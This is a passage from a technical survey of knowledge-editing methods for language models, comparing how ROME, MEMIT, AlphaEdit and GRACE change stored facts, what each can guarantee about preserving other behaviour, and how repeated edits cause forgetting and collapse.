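The fraction follows from a standard identity for inverting a matrix after a rank-one change, which the paper does not use. In the example above, with C₀ = diag(4, 1), c is 1.25, so the update makes 1.25/2.25, or about 56%, of the requested change. The value at k* becomes (1, 2.11) instead of (1, 3). The value at every other key also changes by 56% as much as it would under ROME, and values at keys on the same hyperplane stay fixed.

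MEMIT does not rely on one layer, however. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first searches for a hidden state z at layer 8 that would produce the new answer, using gradient descent much as ROME does. It then works upwards, and at each layer l it sets the target

(z − h(L)) / (L − l + 1)

where L is 8 and h(L) is the current hidden state at that layer. Layer 3 aims to supply a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and layer 8 all that remains. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after each update, so later layers can make up for shortfalls in earlier ones.

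The later layers can't make up for all of the shortfall. If every layer delivered 56% of its target and each contribution reached layer 8 unaltered, 18% of the change would still be missing after six layers. The 56% comes from the two-dimensional example, but a rough estimate for GPT-J is close to it. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so with λ at 15,000 a typical sampled key would receive 16,384/31,384, or about 52%, of its target in each layer. Neither calculation is from the MEMIT paper. Real subjects' keys may receive a larger share, and in a large batch the facts also interfere with one another.

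*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) also describes ROME as imposing an equality and MEMIT as relaxing it to least squares. The measured results are consistent with this. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when facts were inserted into a model one after another, ROME's efficacy stayed at 100% until the model collapsed, while MEMIT's was below 100% throughout. When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer on 96.7% of the edited prompts. A partial change is often enough because the new answer only has to score higher than the others, and the search for z targets a score well above that.

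A batch of edits can also satisfy its equations exactly. EMMET generalises ROME to many facts at once, and *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an efficacy of 99.3% for it with 1,024 edits per batch. MEMIT's use of a best fit is thus a design choice. The 0.7% of edits that failed show that satisfying an equation exactly inside a layer doesn't guarantee the model's answer.

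The same paper shows that these methods depend little on which keys are in the preservation set. MEMIT's designers computed about 44 million keys per layer, but Gupta and colleagues got nearly identical scores on GPT-J with about 32,000, though they did not test long sequences of edits. C₀ seems to describe the general spread of keys in the layer rather than a list of facts that the edit must not change.

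### AlphaEdit: exact preservation of some directions

ROME and MEMIT treat preservation as something to trade against other aims. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, make it a constraint. They use a matrix P that removes from any key the directions in which the sampled keys lie, so that PK₀ = 0. They then allow only updates of the form ΔP, which gives

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer returns exactly its old value for every sampled key, however large Δ is. (FORGE, the repair method for toxic words, includes a null-space editor too.)

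To build P, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the sampled keys point along it. Directions with eigenvalue zero are absent from the sample, and together they form its null space. P keeps those directions and discards the rest. AlphaEdit then chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

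where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The middle term keeps the update small, and the last discourages it from disturbing those earlier edits.

The exact version of AlphaEdit cannot write anything if C is invertible, as ROME requires. An invertible C means that the sampled keys span the whole space, so their null space contains only the zero vector and P is zero. Gupta and colleagues count 6,400 independent keys as enough to span the space in GPT-2 XL, and 16,384 in GPT-J. Fang and colleagues build K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They acknowledge that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, and keep every direction with an eigenvalue of up to 0.01.

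With this cut-off, AlphaEdit exactly preserves the value of any key made up entirely of discarded directions. The sampled keys lie close to that set but usually not in it. The definition of P still implies, though the paper doesn't state this, that the squared changes over all the sampled keys add up to at most 0.01 × ‖ΔP‖². This is a stronger kind of guarantee about the layer than ROME or MEMIT offers, but it covers the sample as a whole and does little to limit the change for a key that points mainly along the rare directions.

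The two-dimensional example shows both effects. With C = diag(4, 1), both eigenvalues exceed the cut-off, so P is zero and no edit is possible. If the sample instead gave diag(4, 0.005), P would keep only the second direction, and AlphaEdit's update would have the following effects beside ROME's:

| Key | Shift under ROME | Shift under AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
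| (1, 0) | (0, 0.0025) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1.9975) | (0, 1) |

AlphaEdit leaves (1, 0) unchanged, whereas ROME moves it very slightly. AlphaEdit also makes only half of the requested change, because it penalizes the size of the update. For a first edit of one fact, the fraction of the requested change it makes is p/(1 + p), where p = k*ᵀPk*. If k* has only a small component in the directions that P keeps, the edit barely takes effect.

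Fang and colleagues claim more than this in two places. They write that preserved knowledge and earlier edits both remain unaffected, but the objective only penalizes changes to earlier edits, so those edits can still change. They also write that the model's output stays the same for preserved knowledge. That requires every token of the prompt, not just the subject's name, to have a preserved key in every edited layer. If this condition holds, the first edited layer returns its old values, so the next receives its old keys, and so on through the later layers, leaving the output identical.

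Benchmark results show that AlphaEdit still damages many facts outside its guarantee. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, its score on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects was 67.9%, compared with 89.5% before editing and 51.6% after the same edits with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained 69.0% when they repeated the experiment. AlphaEdit does better than MEMIT, but the model still lost its preference for the right answer in more than a fifth of the cases where it had one before editing. A plausible reason is that unusual names have keys with large components in the rare directions that AlphaEdit uses for writing.

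Suresh and Hariharan point out that the protection depends on one fixed sample of keys, and found that it weakened between 3,000 and 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models. On Gemma 2, which rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the hidden state, efficacy reached only 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the rescaling invalidates the null-space projection. That seems only partly right, because a vector that the edit leaves unchanged is still unchanged after rescaling. The rescaling is more likely to interfere with writing the new value.

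### Comparison with single-layer weight repair

Like ROME, PRDNN (Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair method) changes the weights of one layer, and its changes also affect inputs outside the specification. The main difference is that PRDNN places its exact requirement on the output of the whole network, whereas ROME places it on a vector in the middle of the network and relies on a search to find a vector that leads to the right answer.

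| Method | What it minimises | Exact at the target? | What provably stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | Size of the weight change | Yes, for the network's output at every listed input | Nothing outside the specification |
| ROME | Change in the layer's values on sampled keys | Yes, for the layer's value at k* | The layer's values on one hyperplane of keys |
| MEMIT | Combined error on new facts and sampled keys | No | The layer's values on a set of keys that shrinks as the batch grows |
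| AlphaEdit | Error on new facts, size of the update and change to earlier edits | No | The layer's values for keys made up of discarded directions |

ROME's objective has one advantage over PRDNN's because it measures disturbance on keys that the layer receives, which can differ greatly from the size of the weight change. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* that a ROME update in GPT-2 XL nearly coincides with the strongest component of the edited matrix, so the change to the weights is large.

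Unlike PRDNN, ROME can't prove that a layer is impossible to repair, because a matrix can map a single nonzero key to any value, so ROME's equation always has a solution. If the model still gives the wrong answer, an engineer can't tell whether the layer was unsuitable or the search for v* stopped too soon.

### What a certificate for these edits could cover

With all three editors, an engineer can get a pointwise guarantee by running the final model on the listed prompts. The engineer has to repeat this check after every later edit, because each update changes the same matrices.

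A region guarantee is also within reach for a single layer. The shift at a key is linear in the key, so for any set that linear inequalities describe, a linear program finds the largest shift. For ROME and all keys of length at most ρ, the bound is simply

‖(W' − W)k‖ ≤ ‖Λ‖ · ‖C⁻¹k*‖ · ρ

In the first example, for every key whose two entries are each within 0.1 of those of k*, the edit increases the second entry of the value by between 1.8 and 2.2 and leaves the first unchanged. Establishing this requires no sampling. The same method works for one layer of a MEMIT or AlphaEdit update. With several edited layers, the engineer would have to propagate the bounds from each layer to the next, since a change in one layer alters the keys that reach the next. None of the papers on these editors provides such a certificate, although the calculations take little compute.

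Turning a bound on one layer into a region guarantee on the model's answers is much harder. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so after an edit at layer 18 the shifted values pass through about 30 more. Attention mixes the shifts from different tokens, and each MLP block can amplify them. An engineer would need to prove a limit on that amplification, then show that the resulting change in the logits is smaller than the top answer's lead.

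## What goes wrong after ROME and MEMIT edits

The papers on ROME and MEMIT don't prove any limit on how far an edit can change a model's answers, so the evidence on side effects comes from tests. A single ROME edit occasionally ruins the model, but more often the damage builds up over hundreds or thousands of edits. Edits can also change too little, leaving facts that follow from the edited one unchanged.

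### Single edits that ruin the model

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2024) reported that a single ROME edit can make a language model collapse, so that it no longer predicts ordinary text. The paper detected collapse using perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that come next. Collapsed models typically had perplexities above 1,000.

Two further studies, one of them *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), traced ROME's collapses to its use of two different kinds of key in one calculation, as Cao, Cai and colleagues recount in *DeltaEdit* (2025). One key, k_a, was the average over the random prefixes. The other, k_b, came from the prompt alone. The update was then

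W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k_a)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk_b) / (k_bᵀC⁻¹k_a)

If the two keys are equal, the denominator is always positive. If they differ, it can be close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the earlier two-dimensional example, C = diag(4, 1) and k_a = (1, 1). If k_b is (4, −0.9), the denominator is 0.1 instead of 1.25, so the update is 12.5 times as large for the same change in value. The new matrix still maps k_b exactly to v*, so an edit can score perfectly on efficacy even if it destroys the model.

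Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, measured how often a single edit damages a model's prediction of ordinary text. They applied CounterFact edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and computed perplexity on 1,000 ordinary sentences. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, a few edits caused nearly all the damage. The median edit raised perplexity by 0.008%, and 95% of edits raised it by less than 0.04%, but 0.4% made the model collapse, and the worst multiplied its perplexity by about 80,000. MEMIT caused no collapses.

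The same experiments give the best evidence that engineers can undo an edit. Caddeo and colleagues followed each edit with a second one that had the original answer as its target. On GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the original answer again in 99.9% of cases, and its score on neighbouring subjects rose from 75.6% to 78.4%, about what Meng and colleagues had measured before any editing. On GPT-J, that score rose from 79.0% to 83.9%. But the second edit carries the same risk as the first, and after one of these second edits GPT-J's perplexity was over a million times its original value. An engineer who has kept a copy of the old matrix can restore it instead.

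Perplexity also misses some damage. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) had models write free-form answers and used a second model to compare them with reference answers. A single ROME edit lowered Llama-2 13B's score on unrelated questions from 12.6% to 5.6%. This is much worse than the locality of about 99% in earlier tests, which scored answers more leniently.

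### Forgetting over many edits

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) described how a model under repeated editing first slowly loses earlier edits and other facts, then abruptly collapses. The same year, *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* reported losses in reasoning and question answering.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) measured the gradual phase on Llama-2 7B, using 5,000 trivia facts. The model retained 99.1% of them after one ROME edit, 90.8% after 10 and 58.1% after 50. After 50 MEMIT edits, it retained 72.9%.

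Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the abrupt phase in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, where they edited Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, 100 facts at a time. On tests of general language ability, the model held up for about 1,000 edits, then deteriorated quickly and had almost completely collapsed by 2,000. With AlphaEdit, the model lasted until about 8,000 edits.

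Other tests found damage sooner. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. The model's average score on five general benchmarks fell from 62.1 to 17.5 with ROME and to 25.5 with AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit ended with no successful edits. Ren and colleagues used ROME to edit a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which lost an average of 2.7 points on reasoning benchmarks after 10 edits and nearly all its accuracy after 100.

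The number of edits matters less than whether the editor takes earlier ones into account. In the MEMIT paper, GPT-J gave the new answer on 96.7% of the edited prompts after MEMIT inserted 10,000 question-answering facts together. When Zhang and colleagues inserted 10,000 such facts in 100 batches, the figure was 0.1%. MEMIT's objective protects a sample of the original model's keys but contains no term for the previous batches. By a standard result on recursive least squares, adding each batch's keys to C₀ would give the same final matrix as writing all the facts at once, at least in the simplest case of a single layer with fixed keys and values.

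### Implied facts that stay the same

Changing one fact usually means that others should change too. Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test whether edited models make these related changes, and MQuAKE tests models on questions that combine an edited fact with others. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) sums up the RippleEdits result by saying that edited models begin to have an incoherent understanding of the world.

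Newer models have the same problem. Ren and colleagues made single ROME edits to Llama-2 13B, and the edited model gave the new answer to 57.4% of the edited questions and 51.9% of paraphrases. On questions about aliases, reversed relations and other consequences of the edit, it scored 7.7%, compared with 4.7% before editing. A retrieval method that put the new fact into the prompt scored 47.8%, so the model could often work out the consequences when given the fact. Ren and colleagues also found that, in reasoning models, an edit could produce the right next word while the model's later reasoning returned to the old fact.

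ROME's design makes this likely. If an engineer edits a model to say that the UK's prime minister is Boris Johnson, ROME attaches the new value to the key for "United Kingdom". A question about Theresa May's current job produces the key for her name instead. The edit shifts the value for that key only slightly, and there is no reason for the shift to favour the right answer.

Nishi and colleagues studied the problem using 2,048 artificial entities arranged in three different circular orders. They trained a two-layer transformer on statements about which entity stood one to four places from another, and the model's internal vectors came to form rings as well. If an edit gives an entity a new neighbour, its two-step and three-step relations should change to match. Instead, editing with ROME distorted the rings, and the distortion grew with the distance between the old neighbour and the new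 one. The model then lost facts unrelated to the edit. Nishi and colleagues saw similar distortions for the days of the week in Llama and Mamba models.

Provable repair would not solve this problem by itself, because someone would still have to decide which facts belong in the specification, and that can be difficult. Nishi and colleagues give the example of an edit that transfers Michael Jordan's 1998 most-valuable-player award to Reggie Miller. It isn't clear whether the specification for that edit should keep the fact that Jordan's team reached the finals.

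### Noise from earlier edits

Cao and colleagues offer an explanation for the loss of earlier edits. They write the update for edit i as

Δ_i = α_i β_iᵀ

where α_i is the change that the edit adds to a value, and β_iᵀk determines how much of that change a key k receives. In ROME, with suitable scaling, β_iᵀk is the fraction s(k) from the earlier formula. They define the noise on edit e as

noise_e = ‖Σ_i Δ_i k_e‖² − ‖Δ_e k_e‖²

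which compares the combined effect of all the edits at the key k_e with the effect of the intended edit alone. Expanding the squares gives a sum of terms of the form

(β_iᵀk_e)(α_iᵀα_j)(β_jᵀk_e)

The noise therefore depends on how strongly the key triggers other edits and on whether those edits shift the value in similar directions. By the earlier estimate, a ROME edit on GPT-2 XL shifts the value for a typical unrelated key by about 1.25% of the intended change. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, they add up like a random walk and reach roughly 12.5% after 100 edits and 100% after 6,400, but if they all point in the same direction, they reach 100% after about 80.

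In tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, editing success fell slowly as the noise grew, then sharply once the noise passed a threshold. Keys triggered unrelated edits much less under AlphaEdit than under MEMIT, but AlphaEdit's performance still declined. Cao and colleagues therefore proposed DeltaEdit, which also makes a new α perpendicular to the earlier ones when their accumulated effect on the new key becomes too large.

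This reduces the noise without eliminating it, because the terms with i = j remain even if every α is perpendicular to the others, and those terms are never negative. Room for perpendicular vectors is also limited. DeltaEdit avoids at most three-quarters of the available dimensions, or 3,072 in Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues tested it on that model with 3,000 edits, just short of the limit. Efficacy was 98.6%, and the score on neighbouring subjects was 78.7%, compared with 64.4% for AlphaEdit.

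### Dominant directions and REVIVE

Zhang and colleagues explain collapse through the weight matrix itself. They use the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate input–output pairs:

W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

An input along v_i produces an output along u_i, scaled by σ_i. The pairs with the largest σ_i are the dominant ones. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the most dominant pairs, which together account for 5% of the sum of the σ_i, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on general language tests. Random changes of the same size did far more harm in dominant directions than in weak ones. Over the course of 2,000 MEMIT edits, the dominant directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

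The timing doesn't quite fit the idea that this rotation causes the collapse. Performance fell quickly after about 1,000 edits, but the overall similarity of the dominant part dropped sharply only after about 1,500. The weights were also growing. In one layer of GPT-J, the norm of the matrix rose from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits. An update that large would rotate the dominant directions regardless of what started the damage.

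Better evidence comes from REVIVE, a filter that Zhang and colleagues add to existing editors. It removes every part of an update that takes input from a dominant v_i or adds output along a dominant u_i. By default, it protects the pairs that make up 10% of the total. The table gives the results for CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. Random preferences would score 50% on neighbouring subjects.

| Editor | Edits | New answer preferred | On paraphrases | Original answer preferred for neighbouring subjects |
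|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 89.7% |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 62.3% | 55.0% | 48.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 95.6% | 84.6% | 62.2% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 20,000 | 91.9% | 79.7% | 56.9% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 20,000 | 97.5% | 87.2% | 57.7% |

After 10,000 edits, models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their performance on general language tests. REVIVE therefore prevents collapse, but it doesn't make edits local, since the model had lost more than a third of its correct preferences about neighbouring subjects after 20,000 MEMIT edits. The experiment doesn't show what causes the collapse, because REVIVE held the norm of the GPT-J matrix to 163, and limiting the norm's growth might have helped by itself.

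The filter gives an exact guarantee about the layer, although the paper doesn't put it this way. An update leaves the output along each protected u_i unchanged for every possible key. A key made up only of protected v_i keeps its old value entirely. Real keys usually have components in other directions, so their values can still change.

### Low-variance directions

Ren and colleagues locate the weakness at the other end of the scale, in directions along which a layer's hidden states hardly vary. For each direction k they compute

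R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

where c_k is the change that an edit causes along that direction, and σ_k/√n is the typical size of the hidden states along it, measured over n inputs. (Here σ_k comes from the hidden states, not the weights.) If σ_k is tiny, even a small edit gives a large R_k. Their theorem amounts to this observation, and it follows directly from the definition. To apply it to editing, they assume that hidden states are squeezed into relatively few directions, that each edit is small, and that the directions stay put from one edit to the next. If repeated edits all push the same way, R_k then grows in proportion to their number.

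After a single ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit edit to Llama 3.1 8B, R_k exceeded 1 in over 99.9% of directions in every layer reported. Most single edits leave the model working, so R_k seems to exceed 1 too often to be a useful warning. In layer 5, the average R_k was 339 for all three editors, but nearly all of that average came from one direction out of 4,096, where R_k reached 1.38 million. With MEND, R_k exceeded 1 in at most 14 directions in the layers measured, yet models collapse faster under repeated editing with MEND than with the other three editors.

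Ren and colleagues found that larger values of R_k correlated with worse performance for ROME and, on most measures, for MEMIT. But both R_k and the damage tend to grow with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Zhang and colleagues found that changes in the weakest directions of a weight matrix do little harm, which is another reason to doubt that R_k causes the damage. Ren and colleagues call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis and say that a large R_k doesn't directly imply failure.

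### The argument for a limit of 13 edits

Guo argues that no edit can achieve both perfect locality and perfect generalisation, and calculates that Llama-2 7B can take only about 13 edits before locality breaks down. The argument treats a layer as a d × d matrix that stores n facts, each with its own key. It assumes that α = n/d is greater than 1 and that keys are nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of at most c/√d. "Perfect generalisation" here means only that the layer returns exactly the new value for the edited key, which is the equation ROME uses and doesn't involve paraphrases.

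The central claim is correct. The same obstacle stops the exact version of AlphaEdit from making any edit when the sampled keys span the whole space. Guo adds that the values for other keys must move by an average of at least

(c/√d)(1 − 1/α)

times the size of the intended change. For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, c = 1.10 and α = 2.1, which gives about 0.9%. This is close to the earlier estimate of 1.25% for GPT-2 XL.

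The limit on the number of edits has weaker support. Guo sets a tolerance τ = 0.1 for the total shift and an average edit size η = 0.87, and obtains

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α)) ≈ 12.8

This formula adds the shifts as if they all reinforced one another. But the proof treats the edits as independent, so the variance of the total shift grows in proportion to K, and the typical total shift grows only as √K. Using the variance in Guo's proof with the same numbers gives a limit of about 85. A minimum shift for each edit also doesn't guarantee a minimum total shift, because shifts can cancel.

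The choice of d is also questionable, because the keys that ROME uses in Llama-2 7B have 11,008 entries, not 4,096. With d = 11,008 and n still at about 8,600, α would be less than 1 and the theorem wouldn't apply. The layer surely receives far more than 11,008 different keys, so the central claim still holds, but the figure of 13 is no longer supported.

Guo reports that observed limits were within about 6% of the predictions on four models. But Guo chose τ based on when retention of trivia facts starts to suffer, then used the same retention test to confirm the limit. Retention declined steadily, with no sudden change near 13 edits. For MEMIT, which edited three layers, the formula predicts a limit of 38 edits, but retention had already fallen to 83.7% after 25.

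Much longer runs also contradict the number. After DeltaEdit made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, a model with the same hidden size, the score on neighbouring subjects was 78.7%. Jeong and colleagues' own method, KLOD, fine-tunes one matrix but stops raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough, and penalises changes to the relative probabilities of other words. After 3,000 question-answering edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was correct on 86.9% of paraphrases and 86.5% of unrelated predictions were unchanged. KLOD is weaker evidence against the number, since Guo's formula allows more edits when each update has a higher rank. Guo also describes K* as a guideline, not a strict limit for every sequence.

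There seems to be a trade-off between preserving facts about neighbouring subjects and making edits carry over to paraphrases. When Zhang and colleagues raised REVIVE's protection from 5% to 30% of the total, the score on neighbouring subjects after 10,000 edits rose from 59.7% to 71.9%, but success on paraphrases fell from 86.0% to 67.6%. Current editors are probably some way from the best possible balance. On Qwen2.5 7B, KLOD did better than another fine-tuning method, LocFT-BF, on both paraphrases (68.1% against 55.2%) and unrelated prompts (29.5% against 8.1%).

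### Which failures a preservation constraint could prevent

A preservation constraint protects a finite list of keys or prompts. It can prevent widespread damage, or damage to facts an engineer can list in advance.

| Failure | Missing guarantee | Could a constraint on a finite set prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| One ROME edit makes the model collapse | An upper limit on the change in the layer's output | Yes, because almost any sample of ordinary text would reveal the damage |
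| Later edits overwrite earlier ones | Edits that coexist | Yes, while the layer has room, because the earlier edits form a known list |
| General abilities decline | Unchanged behaviour outside the edit's scope | Partly, because a sample detects broad losses but can miss narrow ones |
| Answers about neighbouring subjects change | Locality for every key, including unsampled ones | No |
| Implied facts stay the same | A specification that includes them | No |

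An engineer could check for the risk of single-edit collapse before running the edited model. They would compute the bound ‖Λ‖ · ‖C⁻¹k*‖ · ρ from the previous section, with k_a in place of k*, and reject any edit whose bound was far above the usual range.

Neighbouring subjects are harder to protect. As with AlphaEdit, no edit is possible if the listed keys span the whole space, and if they span less, an edit can still change the values for unlisted keys. Adding more names to the list protects more subjects but leaves less room for the edit.

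A constraint can keep implied facts wrong after an edit. This happens when the preservation set includes the old answer to a question whose answer the edit should have changed.

ROME and MEMIT edits cause problems with neighbouring subjects because the change they make has to be linear in the key. REASSURE's patches and GRACE's gate are not linear, so they can switch a correction off outside a chosen region.

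## How GRACE's codebook and deferral radii work, and how close they come to a local patch

GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) leaves all the model's weights unchanged and keeps its corrections in a list at one layer. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues designed it for models already in use (*Aging with GRACE*, 2022), where errors turn up one at a time and the engineer has only the faulty input and its correct answer. Of the four editors, GRACE looks most like a REASSURE patch, because it applies a correction inside a stated region and computes the old function everywhere else. But its regions contain hidden states instead of inputs, and it comes with no proof that the correction is right throughout a region.

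### The codebook and the deferral rule

GRACE keeps a list, called the codebook, at a layer the engineer chooses. Each entry has a key, a value and a deferral radius. The key k_i is the vector that entered the layer when the model made the error. The value v_i is the vector the layer returns in place of its usual output when the entry applies. The deferral radius ε_i sets how close another vector must be to the key for the entry to apply.

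When a new input arrives, the model runs as usual up to the chosen layer and produces a vector h. GRACE finds the nearest key by ordinary Euclidean distance and sets the layer's output to

v_i if ‖h − k_i‖ < ε_i, and f_l(h) otherwise

where i is the nearest entry and f_l is the layer's original computation. In the second case GRACE defers to the model.

Only the nearest key counts. An input can lie well inside one key's ball and still get the original model's answer, if its nearest key is a different one with a smaller radius. So an edit applies in the part of its ball that is closer to its own key than to any other. Being closer to k_i than to k_j is a linear condition on h:

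2(k_j − k_i)·h < ‖k_j‖² − ‖k_i‖²

Each region is therefore a ball with flat slices cut off, and anyone with the codebook can test whether a hidden state lies in the region.

A transformer has a hidden state for every token, so the engineer must also decide which tokens receive the value. Hartvigsen and colleagues found it reasonable to copy the value to every token for tasks like classification. For models that generate text, they replace only the vector of the prompt's last token.

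To find the value, GRACE starts from a random vector and takes 100 steps of gradient descent on the model's loss for the correct answer. In the T5 model that Hartvigsen and colleagues edited, an entry takes only 1,024 numbers for the key, 512 for the value and one for the radius.

### Adding, expanding and splitting

Suppose the model errs on an input with hidden state h. Let d be the distance from h to the nearest key, ε that key's radius, and ε_init the default radius for new entries. The published algorithm has three cases.

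If d is greater than ε + ε_init, a new ball would not overlap the nearest one, so GRACE adds an entry with key h, a newly trained value and radius ε_init. If the balls would overlap and the nearest entry already gives the right answer, GRACE trains no new value and expands that entry's radius to ε + ε_init, which is enough to reach h. If the balls would overlap and the nearest entry gives a different answer, GRACE adds an entry for h and sets both radii to d/2, so that the two balls just touch.

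To see how a split changes an earlier edit, suppose hidden states are single numbers and ε_init is 1. The codebook has one entry, with key 0, radius 1 and answer A. The model then errs at 1.5, where the answer should be B. The distance between 0 and 1.5 is less than the sum of the first entry's radius and ε_init (1 + 1), so GRACE splits. The first entry's radius shrinks from 1 to 0.75, and the new entry also gets a radius of 0.75.

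| Hidden state | Answer before the second edit | Answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | A | Original model's answer |
| 0 | A | A |
| 0.9 | A | B |
| 1.5 | Original model's answer | B |

The input at 0.9 is now 0.6 from the new key and 0.9 from the old one, so it gets B. The input at −0.9 also loses its correction, even though it is on the opposite side of the old key from the new edit.

The engineer had not corrected either of those inputs by hand, but a split can also undo a deliberate correction if GRACE made it by expanding a radius. For example, if GRACE again starts with key 0, radius 1 and answer A, correcting an error at 1.8 to A expands the radius to 2. Correcting an error at 2.2 to B then causes a split that sets both radii to 1.1. The input at 1.8 now gets B because it is only 0.4 from the new key.

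Hidden states that are themselves keys are safer, because a key is at distance zero from itself and no later entry can be nearer. The exception is a prompt whose correct answer changes a second time. Then d is zero, the split sets both radii to zero, and under the printed rule neither entry ever applies again. The engineer would have to delete the old entry before adding the new one, which is easy because the codebook is separate from the model.

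### GRACE beside REASSURE

| Feature | REASSURE on raw inputs | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Region | A polytope of inputs on which the network is linear | A ball of hidden states, cut off where another key is nearer |
| Outside the region | The patch is zero beyond a thin margin | The original computation runs, with no margin |
| At the edge | The output changes continuously | The output jumps |
| Source of the correction | A linear program, which covers the whole region | Gradient descent, which aims at the edited input |
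| Effect of later patches | They cannot make a repaired region incorrect | They can take over or uncover parts of an earlier ball |

GRACE does best on the second row. When it defers, the output is exactly the original model's, though for generated text the gate has to stay closed at every token where GRACE tests it. This guarantee is stronger than REASSURE's in one respect, because GRACE has no margin for an engineer to check.

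GRACE's output jumps at the edge of a deferral radius. Fu and Li count continuity among the properties a good repair should have, and GRACE breaks it as PatchPro's boxes do. The jump probably matters less for text than for images, since no continuous path leads from one prompt to another. However, rounding differences between hardware could change the answer to a prompt whose hidden state lies almost exactly on the edge.

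Frozen weights also make it easy to protect any finite list of prompts, although GRACE does not do this. An engineer would compute each protected prompt's hidden state once and keep every radius smaller than the distance from its key to the nearest protected state. Unlike AlphaEdit, GRACE would always have capacity to protect more prompts, because a radius can always shrink further. This fails only if a protected prompt has the same hidden state as a key. Hartvigsen and colleagues instead set ε_init by hand, at 0.5 for question answering and 1.0 for their other two tasks, and suggest that it could be tuned with outside data.

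GRACE doesn't guarantee that an edit will correct the answer. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that a new value can fail to do so, in which case even an identical input would need editing again. GRACE is therefore neither sound nor complete in Fu and Li's sense. As with ROME, running the edited prompt shows whether the edit worked. With GRACE, though, later edits to other prompts can't change the answer, because the weights never change and a stored key stays nearest to its own prompt.

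### What holds inside a ball

GRACE could match REASSURE's guarantee for the whole region with very little computation in one setting, where the value replaces the complete hidden state of every token. The later layers then receive the same vector at every position, whatever the prompt was, so their output depends only on the number of tokens. One run of the model gives the output for every hidden state in the region for a given number of tokens, and a hundred runs cover all lengths up to a hundred.

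This argument follows from how a transformer computes, though it is not in the GRACE paper. It resembles Fu and Li's proof of completeness, which also relies on a constant output. For a model that generates text, the argument covers only the first new token, because each generated token passes through the early layers, where attention can still draw on the original prompt.

The argument fails if GRACE replaces only the last token's vector, as it does in text generation. The other tokens keep their hidden states, and attention in the later layers mixes these into the last token. Two prompts can have nearly the same hidden state at the last token but different ones at every earlier token, so the model may answer them differently even though both are in the ball.

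It also fails if the value replaces only part of a layer's output, as it did in all three of the paper's main experiments, where GRACE acted on a module inside an MLP block. A layer's output is the sum h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), and fixing m(l) leaves the first two terms free to vary. The ball does not limit them much, because T5 and GPT-2 rescale the vector h(l−1) + a(l) before it enters the MLP block, so doubling its length leaves the key unchanged. For example, if the edited block returns (0, 2), the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) produce the same key but give layer outputs of (1, 2) and (2, 2).

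To get the region guarantee, an engineer could put the codebook on a layer's complete output and copy the value to every token. This erases all the information about the prompt that later layers would have received. That is acceptable for a classifier, which only has to return a label, but not for a model that has to continue a particular text.

Replacing every input token may also reduce accuracy. When Hartvigsen and colleagues edited an early block of T5, the model kept its old answers better if they replaced only the last input token. At a late block, replacing all of them worked better for this, but few edits succeeded there with any of the options.

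### From hidden states to prompts

Even a proof that covered the whole ball would not identify which prompts fall inside it. An engineer can easily check a single prompt by running the layers below the codebook and measuring the distance from the resulting activation to the ball's center.

Finding which prompts land in the ball is much harder, as it is for REASSURE's patches on features. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens, so nobody can check them all. The ball also contains infinitely many vectors that no prompt produces, and it might miss paraphrases that the engineer cares about. Sutton and colleagues bound the probability that an unrelated prompt lands in such a region, which is useful but does not identify the prompts that do.

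The codebook lets an engineer look up which known prompts share an entry. In the T5 experiment, one "soprano" entry corrected the model's answers to three wordings of a question about the singer Gemma Bosini's voice.

### The original experiments

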